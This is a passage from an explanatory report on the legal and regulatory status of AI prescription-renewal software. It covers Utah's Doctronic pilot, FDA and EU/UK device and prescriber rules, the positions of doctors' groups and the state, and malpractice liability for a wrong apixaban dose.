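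Advice given directly to patients doesn't qualify, because the exemption covers recommendations to professionals. The FDA leaves some low-risk patient software alone under other policies. Nolla's app seems to fall outside the exemption because it analyses pictures of the face and because it will eventually prescribe without a doctor's prior approval. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in comments to ASCO AI in Oncology whether the app is a device and, if so, whether it has the permission it needs. The state answers that its agreements don't affect the FDA's authority.

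The agency declined to comment on the Doctronic renewal pilot and described the issue as outside its remit, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now* by the law firm Dinsmore.

### Who may issue a prescription

Approval as a medical device would not by itself allow software to prescribe. US federal law lets only licensed practitioners prescribe prescription drugs, and the states decide whom to license. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a House bill, would let an AI system count as a practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. The bill went to a House committee in January 2025 and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

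In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles asks whether some states will instead pass laws that allow only living, licensed people to issue prescriptions. It also asks whether a pharmacy in another state could accept a prescription renewed by AI.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers software whose maker intends it to inform treatment decisions. Such software normally needs an assessment by an outside body, and the requirements get stricter if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Unlike the FDA's guidance, the regulation does not distinguish between software that offers several options and software that gives one specific order. The EU's AI Act will add requirements for many of these devices, but those requirements did not yet apply in December 2026.

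Britain's medicines regulator gives dose calculation as an example of decision support that usually counts as a medical device. In both places the maker's stated purpose matters, so a general chatbot that can calculate a dose may not count as one if its maker doesn't offer it for medical use.

Neither the EU nor Britain treats software as a prescriber. Under EU rules, only a member of a regulated health profession may issue a prescription that crosses borders, and British regulations list the professions that may prescribe. A model can draft a prescription in either place, but a qualified person must issue it.

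### Doctors, companies and the state

The American Medical Association, the main US doctors' organisation, wants AI to support doctors, not replace them. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. Axios reports that critics also worry that people with addictions might manipulate an automated system into giving them drugs. Excluding controlled substances reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because people can misuse other drugs. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook".

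Supporters argue that the current system also harms patients. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, since people also stop taking medicines because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness. But a fair comparison with the current system has to count patients who run out of a drug such as a blood thinner while waiting for an appointment.

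Utah's officials make the same argument about access, especially in rural areas with few doctors. The day after the medical board sent its letter, they refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). They added that practising medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch.

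The state responded to some of the criticism. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require Doctronic to use patients' existing health records. The state's slides for the board list better use of health records among the improvements to the pilot. These records could help with the apixaban problem because they might contain the patient's weight and latest creatinine result. The board now also has a working group that comments on new proposals, of which the state had about 40.

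### Liability for a wrong dose

Every prescription in the Utah pilots carries the name of a licensed doctor. Patients can still sue for malpractice, and the companies must have insurance that covers harm from AI or be able to pay claims themselves. According to the state's FAQ, the companies may not use their terms of service to disclaim liability broadly.

That last condition addresses an early criticism. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises a commentary by Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law. She thought the pilot deserved serious consideration but objected that Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for harm and that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. The state has since started an outside evaluation and listed clearer liability terms among its changes.

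The named doctor's position is less clear. In the original agreement, Utah promised not to enforce certain conduct rules against a doctor who is only the named prescriber of an AI renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. The state's FAQ, however, describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched". The promise could protect a doctor from state discipline over a renewal, such as losing a licence, but it doesn't stop a patient from suing.

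It is also uncertain how a court would divide blame between the doctor and the company. Mello told Marketplace in June (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts had not settled whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because few such cases had reached them. With the apixaban renewal, a patient might blame the doctor whose name was on it, the company whose software did not collect her weight, or the doctor who wrote the original prescription, although that dose was correct at the time.
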